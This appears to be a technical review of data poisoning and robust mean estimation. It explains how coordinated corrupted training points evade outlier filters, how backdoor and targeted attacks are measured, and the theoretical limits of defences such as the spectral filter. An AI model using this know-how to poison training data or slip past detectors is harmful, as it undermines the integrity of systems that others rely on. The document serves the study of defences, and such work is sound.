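# Harm from corrupted training points that outlier detection misses

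## Corrupted training points, outlier detectors and measures of harm

Data poisoning means placing false examples in a machine-learning system's training data so that the trained system makes mistakes. Training data also pick up unintended errors. A *corrupted point* is any training example that does not come from the distribution the system ought to learn, and a *poisoned point* is a corrupted point that somebody placed deliberately. The common first defence is to delete outliers, the examples that lie unusually far from the others, before training begins, but some corrupted points remain. How much damage these can do is an old question in robust statistics, a field that dates from the 1960s, and a newer one in computer security, where NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006.

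Corrupted points can easily enter training data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes outsiders who put material on the web and wait for a crawler to collect it, or who send examples directly to a system that learns from its users, such as a spam filter or a chatbot. In federated learning, many users' devices jointly train one model, and each participant has full control over the data on their own device.

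### How one example moves a trained model

Take a spam filter that sorts messages into two classes. Each message becomes a list of numbers x (word counts, say) with a label y, which is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. A linear classifier holds one weight per number, collected in a vector θ, and predicts the sign of the weighted sum θ·x. Training means choosing the θ with the smallest average *loss*, a number that measures how badly the classifier fits an example. The running case here is the hinge loss:

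ℓ(θ; x, y) = max(0, 1 − y θ·x)

The product y θ·x, called the margin, is positive when the prediction is right. An example has a loss of 0 if its margin is 1 or more, a loss of 1 if it lies on the boundary between the classes, and a loss of 10 if its margin is −9. The support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, minimises the average loss plus a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² that keeps the weights small.

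After training, people care about the *test error*, the share of fresh examples that the classifier gets wrong. Test error counts every mistake equally, but the hinge loss grows with the size of the mistake, so in training the example at −9 weighs as much as ten examples on the boundary. An example's pull on θ also grows with the length of x, because the gradient is −yx while the loss is positive. A single example far from the origin can therefore have a large influence. For this reason, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, call a defender who trains on all the data "doomed to failure", since in some cases a single poisoned point can change the model arbitrarily.

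The mean of a set of numbers is a simpler example of the same weakness. Moving one of 1,000 numbers by a distance D moves the mean by D/1,000, and D has no limit. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) treats estimating a mean as the building block of more complex procedures such as gradient descent, which is why much of the theory of corrupted data is about means. A filter that deletes distant points limits D, so the remaining harm comes from points within that limit.

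### What the adversary may do

A *contamination model* defines what an adversary may do to the data. Results proved under one contamination model might not hold under another.

Steinhardt and colleagues assume that the attacker can only add training points. The defender trains on n clean examples drawn from the true data distribution, plus εn examples that the attacker chooses. The ratio of corrupted to clean points, ε, is the *poison fraction*. They limit the attacker in this way because deployed systems keep collecting product reviews and user feedback, which anyone can contribute, whereas altering stored records would first require a break-in.

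Theorists usually assume a more powerful adversary. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) defines the strong contamination model, in which the adversary inspects all n samples, removes up to a fixed share of them and replaces them with arbitrary points. The adversary can therefore delete the most informative clean examples as well as insert bad ones.

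Huber's contamination model, from 1964, is the oldest of these and the mildest. Every sample comes from the mixture

(1 − α)P + αQ,

where P is the clean distribution, Q is any distribution the adversary likes, and α is the corrupted share of *all* the data. The adversary commits to Q without seeing the clean samples. The number of corrupted points is then random, as *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) points out, and only its average equals α times the sample size. With 1,000 samples and α = 3%, the count will mostly fall between about 19 and 41. (Kamath's version fixes it at the average, which is simpler and rarely matters.) Between Huber's rule and the strong one sits the oblivious model in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023): the adversary still commits before seeing the samples but may choose the corrupted points jointly,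 where Huber's adversary must draw them independently of each other.

Even under the mildest rule, no estimator's error shrinks to zero as the data set grows if α stays constant. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls Huber's model "quite pessimistic" because of this limit.

These literatures use different denominators for the amount of poison. A poison fraction of ε, measured against the clean data, is a share of ε/(1 + ε) of all the data. Adding 30 poisoned points to 1,000 clean ones gives a poison fraction of 3% and a share of 30/1,030, or 2.9%. The difference is trivial at this level but grows with ε, and a poison fraction of 30% is a share of 23%. Replacing 30 of 1,000 points, rather than adding 30, leaves 970 clean ones, so the poison fraction is 3.1%.

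Contamination models can also restrict which part of an example the attacker controls. In a label-flip attack, the attacker changes only the label y. In a clean-label attack, the attacker controls only the input x, and someone else assigns the label. This happens, for example, when attackers submit files to a malware database that uses antivirus signatures to label them.

The analyses mostly assume a very well-informed attacker. In Steinhardt and colleagues' analysis, the attacker knows the clean training data and the defender's algorithm. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), the attacker also knows the test set. The usual justification is that security should not rest on secrecy, and the assumption does give a worst case. But real attackers will often know less, so the resulting numbers are not forecasts of what a typical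 attacker would achieve.

### Filters that judge a point by its position

A *geometric outlier detector* scores each point by how far it lies from the rest and removes the points with the highest scores. Koh and colleagues tested four such filters and a closely related one that scores points by training loss. In the table, c is the centre (the mean) of the point's own class and c′ is the centre of the other class.

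| Filter | Score of a point (x, y) | Points that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere (also "L2") | ‖x − c‖ | a ball around the class centre |
| Slab | absolute value of (c − c′)·(x − c) | a layer between two parallel planes |
| k-th neighbour | distance from x to its k-th nearest training point | any region with enough points in it |
| Main subspace ("SVD") | ‖x − BBᵀx‖, where the columns of B span the directions in which the data mostly lie | points near that subspace |
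| Training loss | ℓ(θ₀; x, y), where θ₀ comes from training on all the data, unfiltered | points that this first model fits well |

The sphere treats all directions alike. The slab uses only the line between the two class centres, on the assumption that this direction matters for telling the classes apart. Suppose the centres are at (2, 0) and (−2, 0). A point at (2, 50) with the first class's label has a slab score of zero and would pass any slab filter, though it lies 50 units from its centre. A point at (−1, 0) with the same label is only 3 units from its centre, so many sphere filters would keep it, but it is three quarters of the way to the other class's centre, and the slab score reflects this. Defenders therefore tend to combine the two, or at least to bound the slab. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) also caps the length of x, which turns the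 infinite layer into a disc.

Koh and colleagues set k to 5 for the neighbour filter. For the subspace filter, they kept just enough directions to explain 95% of the data's total squared length. The loss filter resembles the slab when the model is linear, except that the direction is set by training. A more elaborate version called Trim fits a model to a subset of the data, refits it on the points with the smallest errors, and repeats until it converges. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) describes Trim as the state of the art for regression at the time.

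### The feasible set, and what "undetected" means

The *feasible set* of a filter is every point the filter would let through, whether or not anyone has submitted it. In the set-up of Koh and colleagues, the defender computes the filter's parameters (the class centres, for example) from the whole training set and chooses a threshold for each class that discards a fixed share of it, typically 5%. The defender then drops everything beyond the threshold and trains on the remainder. The filter therefore deletes 5% of the data even when all of it is clean. If poisoned points make up 3% of the data and are spread evenly over both classes, a 5% cut is large enough to remove every poisoned point, so any that survive do so because clean points scored as more anomalous.

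A corrupted point is *undetected* if it lies inside the feasible set of the filter in use. For example, the point at (2, 50) is undetected by a slab filter but detected by a sphere filter of radius 10. A person might still notice an undetected point. Koh and colleagues allow poisoned word counts that correspond to no grammatical sentence, because they consider data sets too large for anyone to read. Conversely, an image that looks correctly labelled to an expert can still be a statistical outlier. The type of data further restricts the feasible set, since pixel values must lie between 0 and 1 and word counts must be whole numbers.

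If the defender computes the class centres from data that already contain poison, the poison shifts the centres and so changes the feasible set. Steinhardt and colleagues separate such data-dependent filters from fixed ones, whose feasible set the attacker cannot influence. Their main fixed example is an oracle that uses the true class centres. Nobody can build this oracle, but it is a useful benchmark because an attack that gets past it is also a serious concern for any filter that must estimate the same centres. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* assumes a more attainable filter, built from an initial batch of data that the attacker has not altered.

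### Measures of harm

When the learner outputs an estimate, the natural measure of harm is displacement, the straight-line distance ‖μ̂ − μ‖ between the estimated mean and the true one. Displacement has the units of the data. It does not alone determine how many predictions change, because a classifier's predictions can be much more sensitive to shifts in some directions than in others.

For classifiers, the measure of harm depends on the attacker's goal. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) sort attacks by this goal in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*. An *indiscriminate* attack, which NIST calls availability poisoning, is meant to raise the error on all test data. A *targeted* attack is meant to change the output on chosen inputs only. A *backdoor* attack trains the model to behave a certain way only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image.

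*Excess error* is the measure of harm for indiscriminate attacks. It is the test error after training with the corrupted points minus the test error after training on the clean data alone. If a filter is applied before training, excess error also includes any error caused by removing good examples. Dividing excess error by the poison fraction ε gives the *amplification*. In experiments covered in a later section, Koh and colleagues raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24% by adding 3% poison, which is an excess error of 21 percentage points and an amplification of 7. An amplification of 1 would mean that each percentage point of poison adds one percentage point of error. Amplification can change with ε, so a value quoted without ε is hard to interpret.

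Excess error is close to useless for measuring the other attacks. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) makes the reason explicit by giving the attacker two distributions, one where the attack should do damage and one where the model should work as before. A successful targeted attack leaves the average error unchanged, so the measure is whether the prediction on the chosen input changed and, over repeated trials, how often. For backdoors, the measure is the success rate, the share of inputs carrying the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted. This rate needs to be compared with a clean model's, because a clean model will also get some of those inputs wrong. NIST notes that routine monitoring of accuracy usually exposes availability poisoning, which is one more reason not to treat a good test score as proof of clean data.

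Amplification does not carry over to these cases either. Koh and colleagues cite an attack that used 50 poisoned points to change the prediction on a single test example. That adds very little test error per poisoned point, but the attacker may be satisfied with it.

### Accidental and adversarial corruption

Kamath lists curators' mistakes and badly chosen statistical models among the innocent sources of contamination. Outlier filters suit many of these. Errors that arise independently of one another and of the learner tend to have few neighbours and to fit any model of the remaining data poorly. Training-data filters in general assume that poisoned samples are, in NIST's wording, "typically different than regular training samples". Koh and colleagues describe the defender's hope behind this assumption, which is that points resembling clean data should have little power to change the model.

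An adversary can undermine that hope by coordinating the corrupted points. Suppose 1,000 clean measurements follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and 30 corrupted ones are added, each at distance 2 from the centre. None of them stands out, since about 45 of the clean points lie at least as far away. If each corrupted point falls above or below the centre at random, their effects mostly cancel and the mean typically moves by about 0.01. If an adversary puts all 30 on the same side, the mean moves by 0.058, more than five times as far. A filter that scores points by distance from the true centre gives the same scores in both cases. With many dimensions the adversary gains far more, for reasons discussed with the theorems on displacement.

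Coordinated corrupted points can also evade detectors by clustering together. The k-th-neighbour filter flags isolated points, so it can miss a tight cluster. A cluster can also tilt the main subspace towards itself, or cause the first model in the loss filter to fit it. Accidental errors are not always independent either. A faulty sensor or a confused annotator can produce a batch of similar errors, which may pass the neighbour filter just as a planted cluster would.

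Corrupted points can also do harm when they are drawn independently. Huber's adversary must draw them independently but chooses the distribution, which may put them all on the same side. Accidental corruption is milder because nobody chose its distribution with the learner in mind. *Heavy-tailed Contamination is Easier than Adversarial Contamination* (2024) proves a version of this ordering for natural outliers, the extreme values that heavy-tailed distributions produce without interference. It shows that any deterministic estimator that withstands the strong adversary also succeeds with high probability on heavy-tailed data. The converse fails for filters like those in the table, because one that catches every stray error may still pass 30 points that are all shifted in the same direction.

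## Theorems on how far undetected points can move an estimate

In one dimension, 30 corrupted points on the same side of 1,000 clean measurements moved the mean by only 0.058. The harm can be far greater when each example is a long list of numbers, because clean points then lie far from their own centre and corrupted points can lie equally far away without looking unusual. Theorists have worked out how much of this harm a well-chosen estimator can avoid when the goal is only to estimate the mean. Their theorems use ε for the corrupted share of all the data, which differs little from the poison fraction at 3%.

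### Why distance fails in high dimensions

A standard Gaussian point in d dimensions consists of d independent numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1. Its squared distance from the centre is a sum of d squares that average 1 each, so the distance is close to √d. The spread around √d stays at about 0.7 even as d grows. With d = 10,000, nearly all clean points lie between 98 and 102 from the centre.

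Suppose an adversary submits points that are 1 higher than the centre in every coordinate. Each point is √10,000 = 100 from the centre, like a typical clean point, and each coordinate is off by only one standard deviation. If such points make up 3% of the data, they raise the average of every coordinate by 0.03, which shifts the mean by 0.03 × √10,000 = 3. In general the shift is about ε√d. The mean of a million clean points would miss the true centre by only about √(d/n) = 0.1.

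A sphere filter that estimates its centre from the contaminated data does even worse than this suggests. The corrupted points pull the estimated centre 3 units towards them, so they lie about 97 units from it, while the clean points still lie about 100 away. A filter that discards the farthest 5% will therefore discard clean points rather than corrupted ones.

The corrupted points all sit at 100 on the line through the centre along which they were shifted, while clean points mostly fall between −3 and 3 on that line. But the defender does not know which line to check, and every clean point also sits at about 100 on the line that joins it to the centre. The corrupted points, 3% of the data, differ from clean ones only in sharing a single line. If the adversary scattered 30,000 corrupted points among a million in random directions at the same distance, nobody could pick them out, but they would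 typically move the mean by only about 0.02. Diakonikolas and Kane conclude that a defender can ignore most outliers and need only find the "consequential" ones, which deviate in a common direction.

Replacing the mean with a median does not solve the problem. The median of each coordinate withstands a few bad values well, but the corrupted points above would still move it by about 0.04 in every coordinate, for a total shift of nearly 4. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, can also err by order ε√d. Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, tested both medians against a tight cluster of corrupted points at distance √d. Both did considerably worse than estimators designed for adversarial corruption, and with heavy corruption they seemed to do worse than the plain mean.

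### Resilience and the overlap argument

An adversary who can only delete clean points is much weaker than one who can add points. Deleting the top 3% of a Gaussian along any direction moves its mean by only 0.07, whatever the dimension, as long as the sample is large enough. Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017), in *Resilience*, turned this observation into a general condition on clean data. A set S is (σ, ε)-*resilient* around a point μ if

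‖mean(T) − μ‖ ≤ σ for every subset T of S that keeps at least a share 1 − ε of its points.

They then proved that resilience to deleted points is enough to withstand added ones. For example, a dataset of 1,000 points might contain 970 clean points and 30 corrupted ones, with the clean set S resilient around the true mean μ. The clean points are not labelled, so the learner searches for any set S′ of 970 points that is equally resilient around some centre μ′, and returns μ′. At least one such set exists, because S itself qualifies.

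S and S′ each leave out 30 of the 1,000 points, so they share at least 940. Deleting at most 30 of the 970 points in S, or 3.1%, leaves only the shared points. If S is resilient to deletions of that size, the mean of the shared points is within σ of μ. Deleting at most 3.1% of S′ leaves the same shared points, so their mean is also within σ of μ′, and μ and μ′ are at most 2σ apart. For a large Gaussian sample with 3% corruption, 2σ is about 0.14, compared with the shift of 3 that gets past the sphere filter in 10,000 dimensions.

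The learner does not need to identify any corrupted points. The bound holds even if S′ contains all 30, because S′ is resilient, so deleting those 30 would barely move its mean.

Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2019), in *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics*, restated the argument for whole distributions. If two distributions differ in at most a share ε of their probability, then deleting a share ε from each can produce the same distribution, a midpoint between them. When both are resilient, both means are close to the midpoint's mean and therefore to each other. In this version the adversary may produce any distribution, but the worst-case error depends only on how far apart the means of two nearly identical, well-behaved distributions can be.

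The argument holds only if more than half the data is clean. If the adversary controlled half the data, it could submit a shifted copy of S, and the learner could not distinguish the copy from the original.

The search is also too slow to run. There are about 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 970 points out of 1,000, and checking even one such set for resilience requires considering a huge number of its subsets. So the overlap argument shows that the data contain enough information to locate the mean, but it does not give a usable method for doing so.

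### The best error under each assumption

The resilience of the clean data depends on their tails. An adversary who can delete a share ε of the points moves the mean farthest by removing the most extreme ones in some direction. The mean then moves by roughly ε times the average distance of the removed points from the original mean, so the largest possible shift depends on how far out a share ε of the clean data can lie.

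Suppose first that the clean data have *bounded covariance*, meaning the variance in every direction is at most 1. If a share ε lies at distance t, it contributes εt² to the variance, so t can be at most 1/√ε. The mean can then move by about ε × 1/√ε = √ε. A bound on the k-th moment (the average k-th power of the distance along a direction) limits t to about ε^(−1/k) and the shift to about ε^(1−1/k). A larger k rules out more of the tail.

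*Sub-Gaussian* data have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's in any direction. The outermost share ε of the points then lies √log(1/ε) from the mean, up to a constant factor, which gives a shift of ε√log(1/ε).

For exactly Gaussian data, the best error falls to order ε. Because the distribution's whole shape is known, an estimator can rely on its dense middle, as the median does in one dimension, and the adversary gains nothing from extreme points. Tukey's median extends this idea to many dimensions and uses the data along every direction at once. It achieves the optimal error, but computing it is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known or expected.

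The table puts in ε = 0.03 and leaves out constants. The unit is the clean data's standard deviation along a direction.

| Assumption about the clean data | Order of the best error | Value at ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded covariance | √ε | 0.17 |
| Bounded fourth moments | ε^(3/4) | 0.072 |
| Tails that fall off exponentially | ε log(1/ε) | 0.11 |
| Sub-Gaussian | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.056 |
| Gaussian | ε | 0.03 |
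| For comparison: plain mean behind a sphere filter, Gaussian data, d = 10,000 | ε√d | 3 |

Only the last row contains the dimension, but more dimensions require more data. Diakonikolas and Kane give a sample size of order d/ε² for sub-Gaussian data, which is about 11 million points in the running example, again ignoring constants. For data with bounded covariance, the order is d/ε up to logarithmic factors, or about 330,000 points.

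Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026), in *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, separate the cost of corruption from ordinary sampling error. For clean data with bounded p-th moments, where p is at least 2, the optimal error is of order

√(tr Σ / n) + ν₂ √(log(3/δ) / n) + ν_p ε^(1−1/p).

Here tr Σ is the clean data's total variance over all directions, δ is the allowed probability of failure, and ν_p is the p-th root of the largest p-th moment in any direction. With a million points, 10,000 dimensions, unit variances and δ = 1%, the three terms are 0.1, 0.002 and (for p = 2) 0.17. Collecting more data shrinks the first two terms but not the third.

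### Why no estimator can do better

No estimator can improve on these rates by more than a constant factor. The proof uses two clean distributions that have different means but become identical after contamination.

Two one-dimensional Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and means 0.078 apart have almost the same bell curve. Whichever one the clean data come from, an adversary can add points where the other's curve is higher. With 3% contamination, the adversary can produce exactly the same mixture in both cases. A learner with unlimited data from this mixture still cannot know which Gaussian is the clean one, so any estimate of the mean is wrong by at least 0.039 in one of the two cases. The median's worst-case error at this level of contamination is also 0.039, so no estimator has a smaller worst-case error in this setting.

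Under bounded covariance the adversary can move the estimate further, because the difference between the two distributions can lie in the tail. In the first case, every clean measurement equals 0, and the adversary adds points at 5.8 that make up 3% of the data. In the second case, there is no corruption, and the clean distribution itself puts 97% of its mass at 0 and 3% at 5.8. The variance is 0 in the first case and just under 1 in the second, so both distributions satisfy the assumption. The learner sees the same data in both cases, but the true mean is 0 in the first and 0.17 in the second, so any estimate is off by at least 0.087 in one of them. No detector can safely remove the points at 5.8, because they are genuine in the second case.

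Diakonikolas and Kane obtain the sub-Gaussian limit in the same way, but with the disputed mass closer to the centre because the tails must be thinner. They also show that some assumption about the clean distribution is necessary. Without one, all the information about the mean could lie in a fraction ε of the points, and an adversary who can replace points could erase that fraction, leaving the error unbounded. Steinhardt (2018) reports in *Robust learning* that the upper bounds derived from resilience are tight in many cases.

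### The spectral filter

According to the textbook chapter *Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation*, for several decades every known method either took time exponential in the dimension or had an error that grew with the dimension. Around 2016, two groups developed methods that avoided both problems. One of their main tools was a filter that looks for unusual variance instead of unusual points.

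Suppose a share ε of corrupted points moves the mean by s in some direction. These points must then lie about s/ε away along that direction on average, so their squared distances add at least ε × (s/ε)² = s²/ε to the variance. In the running example, s is 3 and ε is 0.03, so the added variance is 9/0.03 = 300, whereas clean data have a variance of 1 in that direction. University of Washington's *Lecture 4* (2025) uses the term *spectral signature* for this kind of increase in variance. "Spectral" refers to the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, the largest of which is the variance in the direction where the data vary most.

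The filter works in rounds:

1. Compute the covariance matrix of the current points and find its top eigenvector, the direction of greatest variance.
2. If the variance in that direction is close to what clean data would have, stop and return the mean.
3. Otherwise, remove or down-weight the points that lie far out in that direction, and go back to the first step.

The defender can find the adversary's direction from the top eigenvector. Each round usually removes some clean points too, so the removal step must be designed to remove more corrupted weight than clean weight.

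The √ε rate follows from the stopping rule. Let g be the vector from the mean of the clean points that remain to the mean of the corrupted points that remain, and let ε be the corrupted share of what remains. The covariance of the whole set then splits exactly into three parts:

Σ = (1 − ε) Σ_clean + ε Σ_corrupted + ε(1 − ε) g gᵀ.

The first two parts cannot be negative in any direction, so the variance along g is at least ε(1 − ε)‖g‖². If the filter stopped because no direction had a variance above V, then ε(1 − ε)‖g‖² ≤ V, and ‖g‖ is at most √(V / (ε(1 − ε))). The corrupted points pull the overall mean away from the clean one by ε‖g‖, which gives

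shift ≤ √(εV / (1 − ε)).

For ε = 0.03 and V = 2, the corrupted points that the filter missed can move the mean by at most 0.25. Removing clean points adds an error that is also of order √ε, because removing a small fraction of points from data with bounded variance moves the mean by only that much. The derivation does not depend on the dimension.

The cap on variance also changes which corrupted points are worth adding. A group at distance 100 along one line can survive only if it makes up less than about 0.02% of the data, and a group that small moves the mean by only about 0.02. The adversary can move the mean further by placing all 3% of its points at a distance of about 8, which uses up the whole cap. Because the spectral filter limits the variance that corrupted points add in total, each one leaves less for the others, whereas a sphere filter judges each point separately and always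 admits another at the permitted distance.

A defender who knows the clean covariance can reach the better rates in the table. If the clean variance is exactly 1 in every direction, the filter can stop once no direction has variance above 1 + λ, for a small λ, and the adversary can use only the excess λ. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that the error is then of order r + √(ελ), where r is the furthest that deleting a share ε of the clean points can move their mean. For sub-Gaussian data, λ can be as small as a constant times ε log(1/ε), and both terms are about ε√log(1/ε).

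Without that knowledge, the defender cannot tell whether a variance of 1.5 in some direction is natural or a sign of poison. Oliveira and colleagues show that their reweighting version of the filter reaches the optimal rate for every p, without knowing p, if the covariance is known or is the same in all directions. For a general unknown covariance, their guarantee stays at order √ε even when the data have many bounded moments, and the next section gives reasons to think no efficient method can do better. Their analysis also requires the trimmed share to be slightly larger than ε and below one third. Above one third, a method that improves its weights step by step can get stuck arbitrarily far from the best solution.

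People who implement the filter have to choose V. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) describes a randomized version that sets V to the top variance of separate, clean samples times a constant between about 4.5 and 9. With a clean variance of 1 and ε = 0.03, the bound above then allows the missed points to shift the estimate by 0.37 to 0.53. This way of choosing V requires samples that the adversary has not touched. Other researchers have applied the same spectral test to the internal representations of neural networks, and the section on classifier experiments covers their results.

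### Constants, real data and other learners

The values in the table are orders of magnitude, and the omitted constants can change their ranking. Data with exponential tails have bounded fourth moments, so their best error cannot be of a higher order than ε^(3/4), yet the table gives them the larger number. Bounds with explicit constants are also looser than the rates suggest. University of Washington's *Lecture 5* (2025) proves an error of at most

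(2√ε + √(εV)) / (1 − ε)

for clean data whose variance is at most 2 in every direction. At ε = 0.03 and V = 2 this is 0.61, more than three times the 0.17 in the table. Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant prove that every set resilient to the deletion of half its points contains a core, at least half its size, with bounded variance. That result connects resilience to the spectral filter, but the bound on the variance is 288σ². Such numbers are artefacts of proofs, and actual errors may be far smaller. They do mean that nobody can read a safe level of corruption off the theorems.

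Anderson and Phillips found that some published algorithms came with "astronomical constants", which they had to replace with reasonable values before running the algorithms. In one of their experiments, where the sample was smaller than the theorems require, the spectral filter did worse than the plain mean. With 500 points in 500 dimensions and 10% corruption, the plain mean was off by 2.47, while the filter, using the threshold from its original code, was off by 13.49.

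The cause was the stopping rule. The code stops when the top variance falls below 1 + 3ε log(1/ε), which is 1.69 at 10% corruption. That is sensible when n is much larger than d, because the top variance of a clean sample is then close to 1. With as many dimensions as points, chance alone pushes it to about 4. The filter therefore never found the data clean enough and kept deleting until very few points were left. (An error of 13.5 is about what the average of three clean points would give.) Anderson and Phillips changed the threshold to

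(1 + √(d/n) + 10/√n)²,

which is about 6 here, and the error fell to 1.07. The mean of the clean points alone would be off by roughly 1.05, so the corrected filter removed almost all of the harm. In this case the theory was sound and someone had applied its large-sample form to a small sample.

The new threshold did not fix the spectral filter's failure on real data. Anderson and Phillips collected 400 sentences that use "field" for farmland and 400 that use it for an area of study, and used four language models to turn each occurrence of the word into a vector. They treated the farmland vectors as clean and mixed in the others as corruption. The corrected filter failed badly on the vectors from all four models, and it was significantly worse than the plain mean even with no corruption. These vectors naturally vary much more in some directions than in others, but the filter assumes equal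 variance in every direction, so it treats the extra variation as corruption.

A related method, which scores each point on many high-variance directions together, came close to the mean of the clean vectors on the same task. But it needed an extra rule to stop deleting points once it had removed twice the expected number of corrupted ones. No theorem predicted that this method would succeed where the spectral filter failed. More data might not have helped the spectral filter. On image vectors of cats contaminated with dogs, it did not clearly beat the plain mean even when points far outnumbered dimensions, and only two of the robust methods did.

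Clean data with several clusters cause a similar problem. In a synthetic test with three equally common clusters, the filter's error grew with the level of corruption in a way it had not on a single Gaussian. Anderson and Phillips suspect that the filter was deleting an entire clean cluster. A defender cannot rule this out by checking the assumptions beforehand, because those assumptions are about the clean points, which arrive mixed with the corrupted ones.

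Each theorem also covers only the estimator it analyses, so a guarantee for the spectral filter does not carry over to a classifier trained on data cleaned by a sphere or slab filter. Zhu and colleagues extend resilience to other learning problems by imposing two conditions on the clean distribution. The best parameters for the full distribution must still do well after any share ε of it is deleted, and any parameters that do well after such a deletion must also do well on the full distribution. For mean estimation, both conditions follow from ordinary resilience, but other problems need their own assumptions.

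In linear regression, for example, if the fourth moments of the inputs (relative to their variance) and of the noise are bounded, the excess squared error is of order ε, given far more than d/ε² samples. This bound applies to an estimator that finds the well-behaved distribution closest to the contaminated data and fits the regression to that distribution. It does not cover deleting the distant points and running ordinary least squares on the rest.

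## Theorems on corruption that no detector can find

A better detector may or may not be able to find the corrupted points that the spectral filter leaves in place. Sometimes the data do not contain the necessary information, as with the two Gaussians that an adversary turned into the same mixture. In other cases the data contain the information but extracting it takes too long, as with the search for a resilient subset. The claim that no fast detector can find some corruption is therefore weaker than the claim that no detector can, and theorists prove the two in different ways.

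### Limits on fast detectors

Nobody knows how to prove that robust mean estimation has no fast algorithm, so theorists instead prove limits for a broad family called *statistical query* algorithms. Such an algorithm submits bounded functions and receives each function's average over the distribution, correct to within a tolerance τ, without seeing individual data points. In practice, estimating an average that accurately takes about 1/τ² samples, so a smaller tolerance corresponds to a larger sample. The spectral filter belongs to this family because the variance along a line is an average. In *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017) report that every known algorithm with a non-trivial guarantee for the problems they study is a statistical query algorithm or can easily be converted to one.

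They defeat these algorithms by hiding the corruption along one line. The data look like a standard Gaussian in every direction perpendicular to a secret direction v. Along v, they follow a specially built curve A with two properties:

- A differs only slightly from a Gaussian with mean ε. It is therefore a lightly corrupted version of clean data whose true mean is ε away from the origin.
- The first m moments of A (the averages of x, x² and so on up to xᵐ) equal those of a Gaussian with mean 0.

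A defender who checks means, variances or any other moment up to the m-th will find nothing wrong in any direction. The (m+1)-th moments may differ, but in d dimensions there are about dᵐ⁺¹ of them to estimate. Projecting the data onto random lines does not help either, because almost every line is nearly perpendicular to v, and the data along such a line are extremely close to Gaussian.

The construction can match roughly log^(1/4)(1/ε) moments, so any statistical query algorithm with an error of order ε needs time of about d raised to the power log^(1/4)(1/ε), up to a constant in the exponent. This is super-polynomial because the exponent grows without bound as ε shrinks. Polynomial-time algorithms can reach an error of ε√log(1/ε), the sub-Gaussian rate from the previous section, and the theorem implies that no polynomial-time statistical query algorithm can improve on it by more than a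 constant factor. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart also give a slower algorithm that reaches an error of order ε in time of about d to the power √log(1/ε).

The practical stakes are smaller than the word "super-polynomial" suggests. At ε = 0.03 the two rates are 0.03 and 0.056, so requiring a fast algorithm increases the displacement by less than a factor of two, ignoring constants. At one corrupted point in a million, the factor is 3.7. The exponent log^(1/4)(1/ε) also grows slowly, from 1.4 at 3% corruption to 1.9 at one in a million. The theorem describes what happens as ε approaches zero, and it does not show that 3% corruption is hard to handle.

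This lower bound does not apply in Huber's contamination model, where a polynomial-time algorithm achieves an error of order ε. To build the curve A, the adversary has to remove clean points in some places and add corrupted ones in others, so that together they disguise the shift. An attacker who can only add data, such as someone posting product reviews, cannot build A.

Fast methods are more limited when the defender does not know the clean covariance. Suppose 3% of the data are corrupted points at distance 4 along some line, and the clean points on that line have mean −0.12 and variance 0.52. The whole data set then has mean 0 and variance 1 along the line, the same as a clean standard Gaussian, so the spectral filter removes nothing even though the mean is off by 0.12. The same construction hides an error in the mean of order √ε for any corrupted fraction ε, which is the rate at which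 the guarantee of Oliveira and colleagues stops improving.

The corrupted points raise the fourth moment (the average fourth power) along that line from 3 to about 8.5, so a defender who knew the line could spot them. But Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas (2026), in *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination*, note that finding a direction with a large fourth moment is intractable in general. This is a reason to doubt that a fast method can beat √ε for arbitrary clean data, though not a proof. If the clean data is Gaussian, its covariance determines its fourth moments, so a fast filter can check those too.

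Some of the other limits in the 2017 paper do hold in Huber's model. If only k of the mean's d coordinates are nonzero, about k log d samples are enough to estimate it, with or without corruption. But with corruption, the known fast algorithms need about k² log d samples, and the lower bound indicates that statistical query algorithms cannot do much better. For k = 100, that is 100 times as many samples. A defender can overcome this by collecting more data.

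### Hiding genuine points

Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas study an adversary who can only remove data points. In *realizable contamination*, each clean point goes missing with a probability between 0 and ε, which the adversary chooses based on the point's value. For example, people with depression are more likely to hand in incomplete questionnaires. An outlier filter cannot help because every remaining point is genuine.

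Realizable contamination is milder than Huber's. With enough data the error can shrink to zero, even if ε is above one half, whereas under Huber's rule it stops at order ε. The difficulty is again computational. For small ε, a statistical query algorithm aiming for an error δ well below ε needs either a number of queries exponential in a power of the dimension d or a sample of roughly d^((ε/δ)²) points, up to constants and logarithms in the exponent. The exponent is around 25 when δ is a fifth of ε and around 100 when δ is a tenth of ε. There is an algorithm whose sample size nearly matches this lower bound, and similar hardness has been proved for several other restricted families of algorithms.

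Within about ε/δ standard deviations of the centre, the curves of two Gaussians with means δ apart differ by a factor of at most about 1 ± ε. The adversary can therefore make one look like the other there by hiding up to a share ε of the points at each location. The shift would still be visible in the tails, but very few points fall there. A small further adjustment near the centre then makes the low moments match exactly.

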